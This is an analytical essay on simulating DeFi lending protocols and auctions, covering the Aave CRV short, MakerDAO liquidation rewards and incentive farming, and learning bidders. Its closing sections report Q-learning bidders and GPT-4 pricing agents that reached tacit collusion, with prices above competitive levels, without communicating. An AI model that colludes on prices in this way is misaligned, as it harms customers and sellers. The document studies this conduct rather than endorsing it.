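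Each of these calculations has a simple formula because it concerns one loan or one sale. A protocol has many loans of different sizes, and each liquidation changes both the loan and the market that the next liquidator faces. The outcome depends on the order of events and on how quickly buyers return. An analyst could get a formula by assuming identical borrowers and a market that recovers at once, but those assumptions would remove the cascade. A simulation can work through the sales one by one. Still, Gauntlet's price equation has no term for the liquidators' own sales, so the strength of any cascade depended on how its simulated order books carried the effect of one sale over to the next, which the paper does not specify.

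### Thirty runs for each setting

Each run simulated one day and assumed $100 million in daily ether trading. Kao and colleagues counted a run as a failure if it ended with more than 1% of the outstanding debt in loans worth more than their collateral. They did 30 runs for each combination of volatility and total debt.

Ether's highest recorded volatility was about 20% a day, in August 2017. At that level no simulation run failed, even with ten times as much borrowing as at the time of the study. Once debt reached $100 million, though, liquidators still had a few risky loans left to liquidate at the end of the day. The protocol stayed safe at any volatility below 35% as long as debt was below one day's trading volume. At 45%, some lenders might have been unable to withdraw their money. Slippage was the liquidators' main cost, taking over 10% of their revenue at 3% volatility and over 30%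 at 50%.

These results identify a useful safe region, but 30 runs are too few to support the figure of less than 1% for any single setting. If the true chance of failure is p, the chance of seeing no failures in 30 independent runs is (1 − p)^30. This falls to 5% when p is about 9.5%, so 30 runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above roughly 10% with 95% confidence. A protocol that failed on one day in twenty would still show no failures in 30 runs about 21% of the time. To show that the rate was below 1% with the same confidence, Gauntlet would have needed 299 runs without a failure.

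Pooling results from different settings helps somewhat. Ten settings with 30 clean runs each give 300 clean runs, enough to put the average failure rate across the settings below 1%. One setting could still fail nearly 10% of the time if the other nine never failed. But it is reasonable to assume that more debt and more volatility never make the protocol safer. In that case, the mildest setting fails no more often than the average, so its failure rate is also below 1%.

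This argument is weakest at the edge of the safe region, where few harsher settings were also safe. The tenfold case is probably near that edge. Its debt is about $250 million, or two and a half days' trading volume, but Kao and colleagues report safety up to 35% volatility only for debt below one day's volume.

Even if the true rate were below 1%, it would be a rate per day, and a crisis can last longer than a day. The historical maximum of 20% came from a weekly index, in which a worse single day might not show up. If no simulated borrower tries to move a price, running more simulations will not show what happens when a borrower does.

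### The short sale on Aave

A month before the attack on Aave, Avraham Eisenberg extracted more than $100 million from another protocol, Mango Markets, by manipulating the price of his collateral. He then publicly discussed ideas for attacking Aave. *Short Squeeze in DeFi Lending Market* (Heimbach, Schertenleib and Wattenhofer, 2023) reconstructs what he did next from blockchain and exchange records.

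Eisenberg deposited USDC, a stablecoin, and borrowed CRV, the token of the exchange Curve. He sold the CRV short, meaning he would profit if he could later buy the tokens back for less. The risk to Aave was that CRV would rise, increasing his debt while the value of his collateral stayed stable. The Compound study examined the opposite risk, that collateral would lose value while the debt stayed fixed in dollars.

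According to Gauntlet's chronology, *Q4-2022 Risk-Off Measures*, he deposited $38.9 million on 13 November and borrowed about 17 million CRV over the following days. On the morning of 22 November he added about $24 million and borrowed another 55 million CRV. The price of CRV fell from $0.61 to $0.41, then rebounded, helped by Curve's publication of a paper about its planned stablecoin. Heimbach and colleagues put the rise at about 75%. Liquidations began at 13:31 and used up all his collateral within the day.

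llamaxyz and Gauntlet (2022), in *[ARC] Repay excess debt in CRV market for Aave V2 ETH*, estimated that his short position peaked at about 92 million CRV, that he lost about $10 million, and that Aave was left with about $1.6 million of bad debt. Heimbach and colleagues count only 77 million CRV borrowed during November. The bad debt was about 2.65 million CRV, so its dollar value changed with the price of CRV.

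CRV suited this trade because more than 15% of its total market value was available to borrow on Aave, enough for one person to shift the price. Interest on CRV loans could reach 307% a year, but that is less than 1% a day. The second version of Aave also based its borrowing limits and liquidation thresholds on the collateral alone. A user could borrow up to 87% of the value of a USDC deposit, with liquidation starting at 89%, whether the borrowed token was stable or as volatile as CRV.

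Part of the loss came from the liquidation rule. *Toxic Liquidation Spirals* (Warmuz, Chaudhary and Pinna, 2022) shows that a liquidation raises a loan's ratio of debt to collateral if that ratio already exceeds 1/(1 + i), where i is the liquidator's bonus. Aave's bonus of 4.5% for USDC puts this threshold at 95.7%. If a borrower owes $90 against $100 of collateral, and a liquidator repays $10 and takes $10.45 of collateral, the ratio falls from 90% to 89.3%. If the borrower owes $96, the loan is still fully covered, but the same repayment leaves $86 of debt against $89.55 of collateral, and the ratio rises to 96.04%. Each further liquidation raises it again, even if prices don't change, and when the collateral runs out, about 31 cents of debt remain.

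A few lines of algebra give this threshold for any protocol with a fixed bonus, including Compound, where it was 95.2%. A simulation that runs the real contracts would reproduce the spiral in any run that reached the threshold, but a count of failed runs would not show where the spiral begins.

The right response is less clear. Warmuz and colleagues simulated 20,000 possible paths for the CRV price over the next 24 hours. Under the existing rule, Aave had bad debt in about 85% of them, averaging $820,000 in those cases. Halting liquidations at the threshold cut the share to about 38% but raised the average to $1.4 million. This lowered the expected loss, but halting is a bet that the price will recover before the debt grows much further.

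### The borrower the models left out

The Compound model assumed that borrowers resemble past borrowers and take prices as given, which excluded a trader like Eisenberg. The simulated borrowers followed past patterns of borrowing against ether, and a random process set ether's price. None of them could borrow a token and sell it to move its price.

Gauntlet's simulations of Aave were more elaborate, with correlated prices for many assets and random gas costs, but they still tested mainly for losses from market swings. Gauntlet's *[ARC] Risk Parameter Updates for Aave V2 and Aave Arc (Fireblocks) 2022-10-06* (2022) defines "value at risk" as the 95th percentile of losses from insolvency in simulations over a range of volatilities. After the attack, llamaxyz and Gauntlet wrote that the actual loss was well within the projected value at risk. That is weak support for the model, because it forecast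 losses from volatile markets and the actual loss had a different cause.

Gauntlet also used its simulations to recommend settings. In August 2022, it proposed lowering the liquidation threshold for CRV collateral from 64% to 61% and raising DAI's from 85% to 90% (Gauntlet, 2022). Both changes make sense if the danger is that collateral loses value. But when someone borrows CRV against a stablecoin, a higher threshold for the stablecoin leaves less excess collateral to cover the loan if CRV rises.

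The threshold for USDC had risen from 85% to 89% over the year before the attack, and participants in the forum thread *[ARC] Risk Parameter Recommendations for Aave V2 ETH (2022-11-22)* (2022) disputed how much this mattered. Gauntlet argued that the threshold would have had to be far below 85% to make a difference, and that the fundamental mistake was allowing a short position so large relative to the supply of CRV. One participant answered that the old threshold would have given liquidators four more percentage points of margin, while the bad debt was only 1% to 2% of the position. Gauntlet accepted this but noted that an attacker could have switched to any other major asset with a high threshold. By the participant's arithmetic, the old threshold might have prevented most of this loss, but Gauntlet's diagnosis is more useful for preparing for the next attack.

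Gauntlet had analysed deliberate manipulation separately after the Mango affair. It set a "security budget" (the capital an attacker might bring) of about $100 million per market and calculated the minimum cost of manipulating each market profitably. Eisenberg's deposits of about $63 million were well within that budget. Gauntlet explained in the same thread that it had assumed a rational attacker, whereas some people will carry out such a strategy at a loss.

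That explanation may understate the flaws in the analysis. A trader who lost $10 million may well have expected a profit, or may have had gains elsewhere that public records do not show. Gauntlet also describes calculating how an attacker would best spend the budget to raise a price, but Eisenberg pushed a price down.

### The limits Gauntlet had proposed

Gauntlet's broader defence is that it had called for limits before the attack. By its own chronology, it opened a discussion of illiquid assets on 17 October, six days after the Mango affair. On 21 October it proposed caps, pauses in borrowing and lower thresholds in several Aave markets. According to the newsletter *Week of October 17, 2022* (2022), these proposals passed with nearly 100% of the vote. In mid-November Gauntlet also proposed freezing REN, CVX and BAL.

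So Gauntlet had certainly seen the general danger, but there is less evidence that it had seen this particular one. Gauntlet's *[ARC] Price Manipulation Implications on Aave* (2022) had called an attack like the one on Mango "much less likely" on Aave, because Aave required more collateral for its loans and that collateral traded in deeper markets. Gauntlet limited its recommendations to certain assets, citing the community's appetite for risk. The chronology's entries from before the attack don't mention a limit on borrowing CRV in the Ethereum market where the attack took place, and Aave stopped such borrowing only afterwards.

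A rival firm, Chaos Labs, reported in the October discussion that its simulations had found several Aave markets open to attack by someone with at least $100 million. So simulations could model a manipulator once the Mango attack had provided an example. But that attack involved inflated collateral, and both firms' advice focused on tokens that a borrower might post as collateral. The later attacker instead posted a safe token and borrowed the illiquid one.

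Even a correct warning on the day of the attack would have come too late, because changing Aave's settings took about five days, including a three-day vote, and Eisenberg did most of his borrowing in one morning.

### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that patterns observed under one policy are a poor guide to the effects of another, because people adapt their behaviour to the policy. This argument, known as the Lucas critique, applies whenever a designer fits agents to data from the old rules and then uses them to test new ones.

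Suppose Compound's records show people holding $200 of ether for every $100 they borrow, under the 75% limit. A designer simulates an 85% limit with the same collateral and debt, and the change looks safe because ether would have to fall by 41%, instead of 33%, before liquidations begin. But perhaps the borrowers chose $200 to survive a fall of one third, which would take only $176 under the new limit. If they reduced their collateral to that amount, liquidations would be as frequent as before, and each would start with only about $18 of collateral above the debt, down from $33.

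Kao and colleagues knew that the margins borrowers keep depend partly on psychology, and they suggested controlled experiments to study this. The problem could still affect their main claim, because if borrowing grows tenfold, about nine tenths of the debt comes from loans that are not in the data. Compound also introduced COMP rewards a month after Gauntlet's researchers presented the study, so the borrowers in the historical data had not experienced that incentive.

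The prospect of a new rule can change behaviour. Curve's founder, Michael Egorov, had a large loan on Aave with CRV as collateral. In 2023, when Aave's community was considering a proposal that would stop him borrowing more, he told DL News that if the vote passed, his incentive would be to borrow as much as possible before the change took effect. He called this "a bad incentive". A simulated borrower fitted to his earlier behaviour would not have reacted to the vote.

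One response to the critique is to give the agent a goal and work out its best strategy under the proposed rules. Gauntlet later did this when setting borrow caps on Aave V3, where a cap limits the total amount of a token that users can borrow. Its model attacker deposits USDC as collateral, borrows a token and sells it. As the token's price falls, so does the value of his debt, which lets him withdraw some collateral. He abandons the rest when that becomes profitable.

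For example, an attacker deposits $100 and borrows 87 tokens at $1 each. He sells them at an average of $0.80, which brings in $69.60 and drives the price down to $0.60. His debt is now worth $52.20, so he needs only $60 of collateral and can withdraw $40. He now has $109.60. If the price then jumps back to $1 before anyone can liquidate the loan, Aave holds $60 of collateral against a debt of $87.

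If the price had fallen only to $0.80, with an average sale at $0.90, he would have ended up with $98.30 and lost money. If the price falls in a straight line as he sells, he has to push it down by about 23% to break even. Gauntlet calculates from the depth of the market how many tokens that would take, and sets the cap no higher than that. The calculation needs no data on past borrowers, but it assumes that the attacker wants to profit from this trade, an assumption Gauntlet had questioned after the CRV episode. The cap doesn't deter an attacker who is willing to take a loss, though it limits the damage he can do.

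## Setting the rewards for MakerDAO's liquidators

In Gauntlet's model of Compound, liquidators were always available and had enough money. On 12 March 2020, MakerDAO, the protocol that issues the stablecoin DAI, had too few liquidators, and some of those ran out of money. MakerDAO's borrowers lock up collateral, such as ether worth at least 150% of the loan, and receive newly created DAI. If the collateral's value falls below the limit, the protocol auctions it to recover the debt plus a penalty, then 13%.

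### The auctions of March 2020

Ether fell 43% that day, from $194 to $111, according to Glassnode's *What Really Happened To MakerDAO?*. The rush of transactions pushed the average gas price to more than six times its usual level. Updates to MakerDAO's price feed got stuck in the queue, and at one point the feed still gave $166 when ether was trading at about $130. When the feed caught up, many loans fell below the limit at once.

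In March 2020, MakerDAO used ascending auctions, in which bidders outbid each other for lots of 50 ether. Each bid locked up the bidder's DAI until someone outbid them or the auction ended. MakerDAO's *The Market Collapse of March 12-13, 2020* (2020) counts about four operators of bidding software. One had technical problems for hours, another ran out of DAI, and the other two began bidding almost nothing. DAI had become so scarce that it traded as high as $1.126. CoinDesk cites a count in which buyers got a 100% discount in 1,462 of 3,994 liquidations. The auctions raised about 5.4 million DAI less than the debts, and MakerDAO covered the shortfall by creating and selling more MKR, the token used to vote on its rules.

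An ascending auction needs at least two bidders who can pay, because the price stops rising when only one is left. Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of DeFi Liquidations*, found that MakerDAO's 6,762 auctions up to April 2021 averaged 1.99 bidders each, though most of them seem to date from the March 2020 crash.

### A falling price and a new reward

MakerDAO's *MIP45* (2021) replaced these auctions with descending ones, in which the price starts high and falls until someone buys. Because the sale settles immediately, a buyer can borrow DAI, buy the ether, sell it on an exchange and repay the loan in a single transaction, with no capital except for gas.

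A lone bidder also has less power over the price. In MakerDAO's example, the price feed gives 1,000 DAI, the auction starts 20% higher at 1,200, and someone has to restart it once the price falls below 720. So the bidder still has to pay at least 72% of the feed's price. However, the feed's price is one to two hours old, so this floor gives less protection when the market moves fast.

The redesign created a new problem. Under the old rules, whoever triggered a liquidation could make the first bid. Under the new ones, triggering brought no advantage, so there was less reason to do it quickly. The designers weren't sure whether this mattered, but they added a reward:

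reward = chip × debt + tip

The chip is a fraction of the debt, and the tip is a flat amount in DAI. The designers justified the chip by reasoning that larger loans put the protocol at greater risk, and the tip by reasoning that the gas for a liquidation costs the same whatever the size of the loan.

ChainSecurity's *Liquidations 2.0*, an audit of the new code, left the choice of settings to a parallel study based on economic simulations. Gauntlet simulated most of the settings, including the starting price and how fast it falls, but not the chip and the tip. Kirillov and Chung (2022) set out to fill this gap in *StableSims* by looking for the smallest rewards that would still get risky loans liquidated quickly.

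### The simulated liquidators

Kirillov and Chung rewrote MakerDAO's contracts in Python instead of running the originals. This made the simulation faster, but it could no longer reveal bugs in the actual code. Each run covered one day in steps of ten minutes, with these participants:

| Participants | Number | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers | 50 | Open one loan at the start with about 10 ether, worth about 175% of the debt, then do nothing |
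| Price updater | 1 | Enter the current ether price at every step |
| Liquidators | 5 | Liquidate a risky loan if the reward exceeds the gas cost |
| Restarters | 5 | Restart an expired auction if the reward exceeds the gas cost |
| Bidders | 5 | Buy a whole lot if they can afford it, the price is low enough (typically 85% of the market price), and reselling would be profitable after gas |

The participants other than the 50 borrowers also opened loans of their own.

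Kirillov and Chung used recorded ether and gas prices from six days on which they expected many liquidations: 5 September 2020 and 11 January, 21 January, 22 February, 19 May and 21 June 2021. They tested chips of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 with tips of 100, 500 and 1,000 DAI. They ran each of the nine pairs ten times with each day's prices, for a total of 540 runs.

The same firm often triggers a liquidation and bids in the auction, and knowing about the auction early is part of the reason to trigger it. The simulation leaves this out, which probably makes the reward look more necessary than it is. It also includes high gas prices but not congestion, so transactions never get stuck, though congestion was a large part of what went wrong in March 2020.

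### Why the flat fee came out ahead

Kirillov and Chung concentrated on 19 May 2021, the worst of the six days. The fastest possible response time is one step, because no one in the simulation can liquidate a loan in the same step it becomes risky.

| Chip | Tip (DAI) | Average response (steps) | Average rewards paid (DAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 100 | 7.126 | 4,705 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.053 | 25,202 |
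| 0.001 | 500 | 1.063 | 18,437 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1.000 | 38,725 |

With the lowest rewards, liquidators took about 71 minutes to respond to a risky loan. Raising the tip to 500 cut the response time by 85.1% and cost an extra 13,731 DAI, a reduction of 0.0062% per DAI. Raising the chip to 0.01 cut it by 85.2% but cost an extra 20,497 DAI, a reduction of 0.0042% per DAI. The higher tip was therefore about 1.5 times as cost-effective. Raising the tip further to 1,000 would cost another 20,289 DAI and save about 38 seconds per loan.

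The speed is explained by the liquidators' rule that a loan waits until the reward exceeds the price of about 300,000 units of gas. For a debt of 20,000 DAI and an ether price of $3,000, the lowest setting pays 120 DAI, enough to cover gas at up to 133 gwei per unit. The higher chip pays 300 DAI and covers 333 gwei, and the tip of 500 pays 520 DAI and covers 578 gwei.

A simple calculation also shows why a flat fee (the tip) tends to be cheaper than a proportional one (the chip). Suppose a liquidation costs 200 DAI in gas, and there are two risky loans, of 10,000 and 100,000 DAI. A flat fee just over 200 DAI gets both liquidated for about 400 DAI. A proportional fee has to be at least 2% to make the smaller loan worth liquidating, and at that rate the two liquidations cost 2,200 DAI. For any group of loans, the proportional fee costs as much as the flat fee multiplied by the ratio of the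 average loan to the smallest. This argument needs no simulation, and it supports Kirillov and Chung's general conclusion that raising the tip is better than raising the chip.

The figure of 1.5 is less general because it depends on loan size. The higher tip adds 400 DAI per loan and the higher chip adds 0.9% of the debt, so raising the tip is cheaper than raising the chip only if the average loan exceeds about 44,000 DAI. If both settings led to the same liquidations and restarts, the totals in the table imply about 32 payments on debts averaging about 68,000 DAI. A typical simulated borrower owed far less, since 10 ether at 175% supports a debt of only 20,000 DAI even at $3,500 per ether. Presumably some of the other participants opened much larger loans. With only the 50 typical borrowers, raising the chip could have been cheaper.

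The case for a higher reward also depends heavily on one day. On the other five days, the average response took 1.415 steps at the lowest setting and 1.155 steps with a tip of 500. Kirillov and Chung recommended 500 as a precaution and did not strongly endorse the exact number.

MakerDAO had meanwhile arrived at a similar setting. Its *Executive Vote* (2021), dated nine days after the May crash, proposed raising the tip from 0 to 300 DAI so that liquidations of smaller loans would run smoothly. Kirillov and Chung instead report that the tip started at 1,000 and fell to 300 in October 2021. They consider the chip of 0.001 and tip of 300 extremely consistent with their findings, although they did not test a tip of 300.

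### Borrowers who liquidate their own loans

All the borrowers in StableSims open their loans before they could react to any reward, but a real borrower can see the tip first and open a loan to collect it. MakerDAO's technical documentation, *Liquidation 2.0 Module*, calls this "incentive farming" and describes an attacker who splits a large loan into many small ones. She waits until the next price, which the feed delays by an hour, is lower than the current one. Then, in a single transaction, she brings her loans to the limit, updates the price, and liquidates them all.

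Let D be the debt of one such loan, t the tip, c the chip, h the penalty rate and g the attacker's gas cost for the whole operation. MakerDAO pays the chip on the debt plus the penalty, so she receives t + c(1 + h)D. She loses the penalty, hD, and the gas. Assume that she gets fair value for her collateral, for example by buying it back in the auction at the market price, and that she owes no interest. Her profit is then

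t + c(1 + h)D − hD − g

and as long as the penalty rate exceeds c(1 + h), this is positive when

D < (t − g) / (h − c(1 + h))

The penalty was still 13% when ether loans moved to the new auctions, according to MakerDAO's *Maker Governance Votes on ETH and WBTC Collateral Integration with Liquidations 2.0*. At that rate, farming pays for any loan smaller than these sizes:

| Chip | Tip (DAI) | Limit if gas costs 100 DAI | Limit if gas costs almost nothing |
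|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | none | 840 DAI |
| 0.001 | 300 | 1,550 DAI | 2,330 DAI |
| 0.001 | 500 | 3,100 DAI | 3,880 DAI |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 6,980 DAI | 7,760 DAI |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 52,900 DAI | 58,800 DAI |

The setting that Kirillov and Chung recommended is much easier to farm than the one it beat, which had a chip of 0.01 and a tip of 100. On a loan of 2,000 DAI under the recommended setting, with gas at 100 DAI, the attacker receives 502 DAI, pays a penalty of 260, and keeps 142 after gas. MakerDAO loses 242. After 28 such loans, it would have lost more than the 6,765 DAI that separated the two settings in the simulation.

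The minimum loan size prevents this. If MakerDAO accepts no loan below 5,000 DAI, nobody can profitably farm a tip of 500. But Kirillov and Chung argue for a higher tip partly because MakerDAO could then avoid raising the minimum, which shuts out people with little money. A higher tip does make small loans worth liquidating, but it also makes them worth farming, so with a tip of 500 the minimum can't safely go below about 3,900 DAI. Kirillov and Chung knew of the farming risk from MakerDAO's documentation and recommended that later work address it.

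MakerDAO's *Flat Kick Incentive*, a guide for voters, states the same condition in words. The two rewards together should be less than the penalty plus the gas for opening and liquidating the loan. It also gives a stricter rule, that the tip alone should be less than the gas. A fixed tip large enough to cover gas in a crisis can hardly meet that rule, because an attacker can wait until gas prices fall. At 20 gwei, with ether at $3,000, 300,000 units of gas cost only $18.

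MakerDAO seems to have applied this logic when it closed down some types of loan in 2022. MakerDAO's *Core Unit MKR Transfer and Advancing Collateral Offboardings* (2022) proposed cutting both the penalty and the tip on these loans to zero. Without a penalty, any tip larger than the gas cost would have made loans of every size profitable to farm.

Rewards that are too low can also change how people borrow. Before the redesign, CoinDesk reported an estimate that the owner of a $1 million loan could split it into 7,800 small ones for about $5,000 in gas. Liquidators showed little interest in loans that small, so the owner could avoid a 13% penalty by spending 0.5% of the loan. Borrowers may therefore split their loans either to avoid liquidation or to be paid for it. StableSims took the loans as given and measured how quickly liquidators respond to a reward, so it did not test which loans the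 reward will attract. A modeller could add a borrower who farms the reward, but anyone who has thought of that strategy can already work out the safe minimum from the inequality. Simulation would help more if it could find such strategies by automated search.

In another version of the attack, the penalty doesn't deter the attacker because a different borrower pays it. MakerDAO limits how much debt can be in auctions at one time, and near the limit it liquidates only as much of a loan as fits. An attacker can buy a little collateral from a running auction to make room, liquidate a small part of someone else's loan, collect the reward and repeat.

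The contract rejects partial liquidations smaller than the minimum loan, so each reward comes with a penalty on at least that much debt. MakerDAO doesn't lose money as long as the minimum is above the limit in the last column of the table and the auctions bring in the penalty. According to the documentation, the auctions may fail to do this when the market or the network is in trouble. A designer can't work out from the inequality how often that would happen, because it depends on how prices, queues and bidders' funds interact on a day like 12 March 2020. A simulation could explore those interactions if it included congestion.

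## Auctions in which the bidders learn

The liquidators in StableSims followed rules that Kirillov and Chung wrote, so they could not discover that farming the reward was profitable. Agents that learn could discover this. Economists have put learning bidders into first- and second-price auctions, where the results can be compared with an exact theoretical prediction.

### Revenue equivalence

In the earlier example, two bidders have values that are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 20, and each bids half their value in a first-price auction. The seller receives half of the higher value. The higher value averages 13.33, so revenue averages 6.67. In a second-price auction the seller receives the lower value, which also averages 6.67.

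The revenue equivalence theorem, which goes back to Vickrey in 1961 and Myerson in 1981, shows that the two formats earn the same on average if the bidders' values are private, independent draws from one distribution, each bidder maximises expected payoff (value minus price), and all play equilibrium strategies. When values are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the equilibrium bid in a first-price auction with N bidders is (N − 1)/N of the bidder's value, so with five bidders, each would bid 80% of their value.

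The result depends on what bidders want. Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner (2024), in *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, point out that advertisers usually hire a firm to bid for them and judge it by its return on investment. For an item worth v bought at price p, that return is (v − p)/p. Truthful bidding is still best in a second-price auction, but in a first-price auction a low price matters much more to these bidders than to bidders who maximise payoff. With two bidders, values between 0 and 1 and a minimum price of 0.05, their formula implies that a bidder with a value of 1 bids about 0.25, half as much as one who maximises payoff. The seller then earns less from the first-price format than from the second-price format, even though all bidders play their equilibrium strategies.

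A bidder also has to know how many rivals there are and how their values are distributed to work out that half is the equilibrium fraction. Advertising software usually lacks this information and has only milliseconds to bid, so it learns from experience.

### How Q-learning works

Q-learning is a standard method of learning by trial and error. For each possible bid b, the algorithm keeps an estimate Q(b) of everything it will earn from now on if it makes that bid now. After each auction it updates the estimate for the bid it has just made:

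new Q(b) = (1 − α) × Q(b) + α × (r + γ × max Q)

Here r is the gain from this auction, and max Q is the highest current estimate for any bid. The learning rate α sets how fast new experience replaces old, and the discount factor γ sets how much future auctions count.

*Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022) sets the learning rate α to 0.05 and the discount factor γ to 0.99. At that γ, a steady income of 1 per auction is worth 100 in total. If two bidders each value an item at 1 and both keep bidding 0.30, each wins half the time and gains an average of 0.35 per auction, which is worth 35 in total.

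Now suppose one bidder's estimates for 0.30 and 0.35 both stand at 35, and it happens to try 0.35 while its rival bids 0.30. It wins and gains 0.65, so its new estimate for 0.35 is

0.95 × 35 + 0.05 × (0.65 + 0.99 × 35) = 35.015

If it had instead bid 0.25 and lost, starting from the same estimate, the estimate for 0.25 would have fallen to about 34.98. These small changes add up over thousands of auctions. The algorithm normally makes the bid with the highest estimate, but at first it picks a bid at random in about one auction in forty, and gradually less often after that.

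This version of Q-learning keeps no record of past bids and has no information about its rival, so it cannot carry out a threat or keep to a bargain.

### Low bids in first-price auctions only

Banchio and Skrzypacz let two of these algorithms bid against each other in a million auctions, and repeated this 1,000 times for each format. The item was always worth 1 to both, and the allowed bids ran from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. In the second-price auction, the bids and the seller's revenue settled at 0.95, the equilibrium of a single auction. In the first-price auction, revenue averaged 0.24, and each bidder gained about 0.38 per auction, compared with 0.025 in the second-price auction.

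Economists call this tacit collusion, an outcome that a cartel would want but that nobody agreed on. Banchio and Skrzypacz tested four explanations of why only one format produced it:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Only the second-price auction has a bid that is best whatever the rival does | Charge the winner a mix of the two bids, which removes this property | Mixes close to the second-price rule still led to competitive bids |
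| Fewer of the higher bids are profitable in a first-price auction, so random trials miss them | Let bidders try only the next bid up or down | The gap remained |
| Bidders in a second-price auction never find their way to low bids | Start both bidders at 0.40 | Second-price bids rose to the competitive level, first-price bids stayed low |
| The winner of a first-price auction gains by bidding only just above the rival | Push the random trials towards low bids in both formats | Bids ended below equilibrium in both |

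They conclude that the last explanation matters most. Suppose both bidders bid 0.30, and then one tries 0.35, wins every auction and stays there. The other now earns nothing at 0.30, so it tries other bids until the two bids match again, say at 0.35. Sharing the wins at that price earns each bidder only 32.5. But the bidder that moved first has hardly bid 0.30 since, so its estimate of what 0.30 earns is still close to 35. When its estimate for 0.35 falls below that, it goes back to 0.30, and by chance its rival may try lower bids at about the same time.

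In a first-price auction, a bidder well above its rival also has a reason to lower its bid, because winning by one step costs less than winning by five. In a second-price auction, the winner's own bid doesn't affect what it pays, so it has no such reason. When Banchio and Skrzypacz kept a little random experimentation going for 100 million auctions, the first-price bids moved among several low levels and never settled.

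Bids did not fall all the way to 0.05, because a bidder that is still trying bids at random almost never wins at 0.05 and so doesn't learn that it could be a good bid. A minimum price can therefore work against the seller. Bids below the minimum cannot win, so bidding there amounts to staying out, and Banchio and Skrzypacz found that such options help the algorithms coordinate on the lowest bids that can win. Adding a third bidder made low bids harder to sustain, but low bids returned when γ rose to 0.999.

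Banchio and Skrzypacz found a simple repair, which was to tell each bidder the highest rival bid as well as whether it had won, and let each algorithm work out what every possible bid would have earned. If the rival has moved to 0.35, a bid of 0.30 would have earned nothing, so the algorithm lowers its estimate for 0.30 and is no longer drawn back to that bid. Over 500 runs, bids rose to around 0.90. Google began giving bidders similar information in 2019, when it moved its display advertising auctions from second-price to first-price. The repair might not work on more capable software, however. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that algorithms that remember recent bids could use the same information to enforce a scheme such as taking turns to win.

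### Why equilibrium theory did not predict the gap

If two bidders who each value the item at 1 meet only once, equilibrium theory predicts bids of 0.95 in both formats, though 0.90 is also an equilibrium in the first-price auction. Revenue should therefore be nearly the same.

Bidders who meet repeatedly can sustain the lowest bid if each threatens to bid 0.95 forever once the other deviates. With m allowed bids, this threat is strong enough in a first-price auction if γ is at least (m − 2)/(2m − 3), and in a second-price auction if it is at least m/(2m − 1). For m = 19, the thresholds are 0.486 and 0.514. A γ of 0.99 is far above both, so the theory of repeated games allows both collusion and competition in either format. If the bidders take turns winning, collusion is even easier to sustain in the second-price auction, where it did not appear. These algorithms also lacked the memory needed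 to carry out a threat.

Equilibrium theory describes the bids that bidders could settle on, but the gap arises from how they adjust their bids. Theorists can analyse that process too. Bichler and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Deng and others that a broad class of learning algorithms reaches equilibrium in this same first-price auction, as long as at least two bidders share the highest value. These algorithms rarely choose bids that have done poorly on average. The proof is a strong reason to ask whether the low bids come from the auction or from the particular way these bidders learn.

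### Other learning algorithms

Bichler and colleagues reproduced the low bids and then changed the learners. Banchio and Skrzypacz had started every estimate above the most a bidder could earn, so that the algorithm would keep experimenting until experience lowered the estimates. When Bichler and colleagues started the estimates at zero and kept the rate of experimentation constant, the same algorithm converged to equilibrium. Lowering γ to 0.25 also brought bids closer to equilibrium.

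Replacing one of the two Q-learners with Exp3, a widely used algorithm that adjusts the probability of each bid according to what that bid has earned, also led to equilibrium, though slowly. Two Exp3 bidders got there quickly. All but a few of the other pairings of common algorithms did the same. Exp3 also learned the equilibrium when each bidder's value changed from auction to auction, as it does in real advertising.

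They therefore doubt that collusion explains why some advertising exchanges reported losing revenue after switching to first-price auctions. Bidders that maximise return on investment would cause such a loss without colluding. In the paper's calculations, revenue could fall by 30% even if only one of two bidders had that goal.

Rawat (2026), in *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid*, compared three families of bidding software while varying many other settings at once:

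| Bidding software | Format that earned more |
|---|---|
| Q-learning, with constant values | Hardly any difference |
| Contextual bandits, which adjust their bids to information about each auction | Second-price |
| Budget pacing, which spreads a fixed budget over many auctions | First-price |

Major advertising platforms use budget-pacing software. The number of bidders mattered more than any setting of the learning algorithms. For Q-learners with constant values, its effect was about 11% of average revenue. Rawat also warns that bidders short of money can produce the same low revenue as bidders that have learned to bid low. A seller who confuses the two may switch to the wrong auction format.

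Rawat's result for Q-learning is an average over many settings, so the gap could still be large at the particular settings that Banchio and Skrzypacz chose. But together, the two studies largely undercut the claim that first-price auctions in general make algorithms collude. The figure of 0.24 is a poor forecast for a seller who doesn't know what software the bidders run. The mechanism still holds, and a designer can look for it elsewhere. Bidders that learn only from their own results can keep returning to low bids if winning narrowly pays more than winning by a wide margin. A single bidder can't bring this about just by choosing the right settings, since the Q-learner facing Exp3 ended at equilibrium, but several clients of one bidding firm might.

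Banchio and Skrzypacz had online advertising in mind. Auctions for a position in a blockchain's next block are also frequent and automated, but neither their study nor the two later ones modelled such an auction, so the results don't show which format would earn more in one.

### Language models as sellers and bidders

A Q-learner starts with no prior knowledge and may need hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, whereas a language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about pricing. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products over 300 periods. Each period, an agent saw up to 100 past periods of prices and of its own sales and profits, along with notes it had written for itself. The agents were not told how demand worked or that their competitor was a program, and they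 could not communicate with each other.

Each unit cost 1 to supply. The products differed somewhat, so the cheaper seller attracted more customers but not all of them. In the single-period equilibrium, both sellers would charge 1.47, while a monopolist that owned both would charge 1.92.

Fish and colleagues compared two prompts that both told the agent to maximise long-run profit and explore different strategies. The first added a reminder not to undermine profitability, and the second added that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. In 21 runs with each prompt, prices generally ended above the competitive level. Over the last 50 periods, they averaged 1.69 with the second prompt and were clearly higher with the first, which also brought total profits close to a monopolist's. The second prompt did not simply supply missing knowledge, since fresh agents given either prompt answered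 yes every time they were asked whether undercutting usually sells more.

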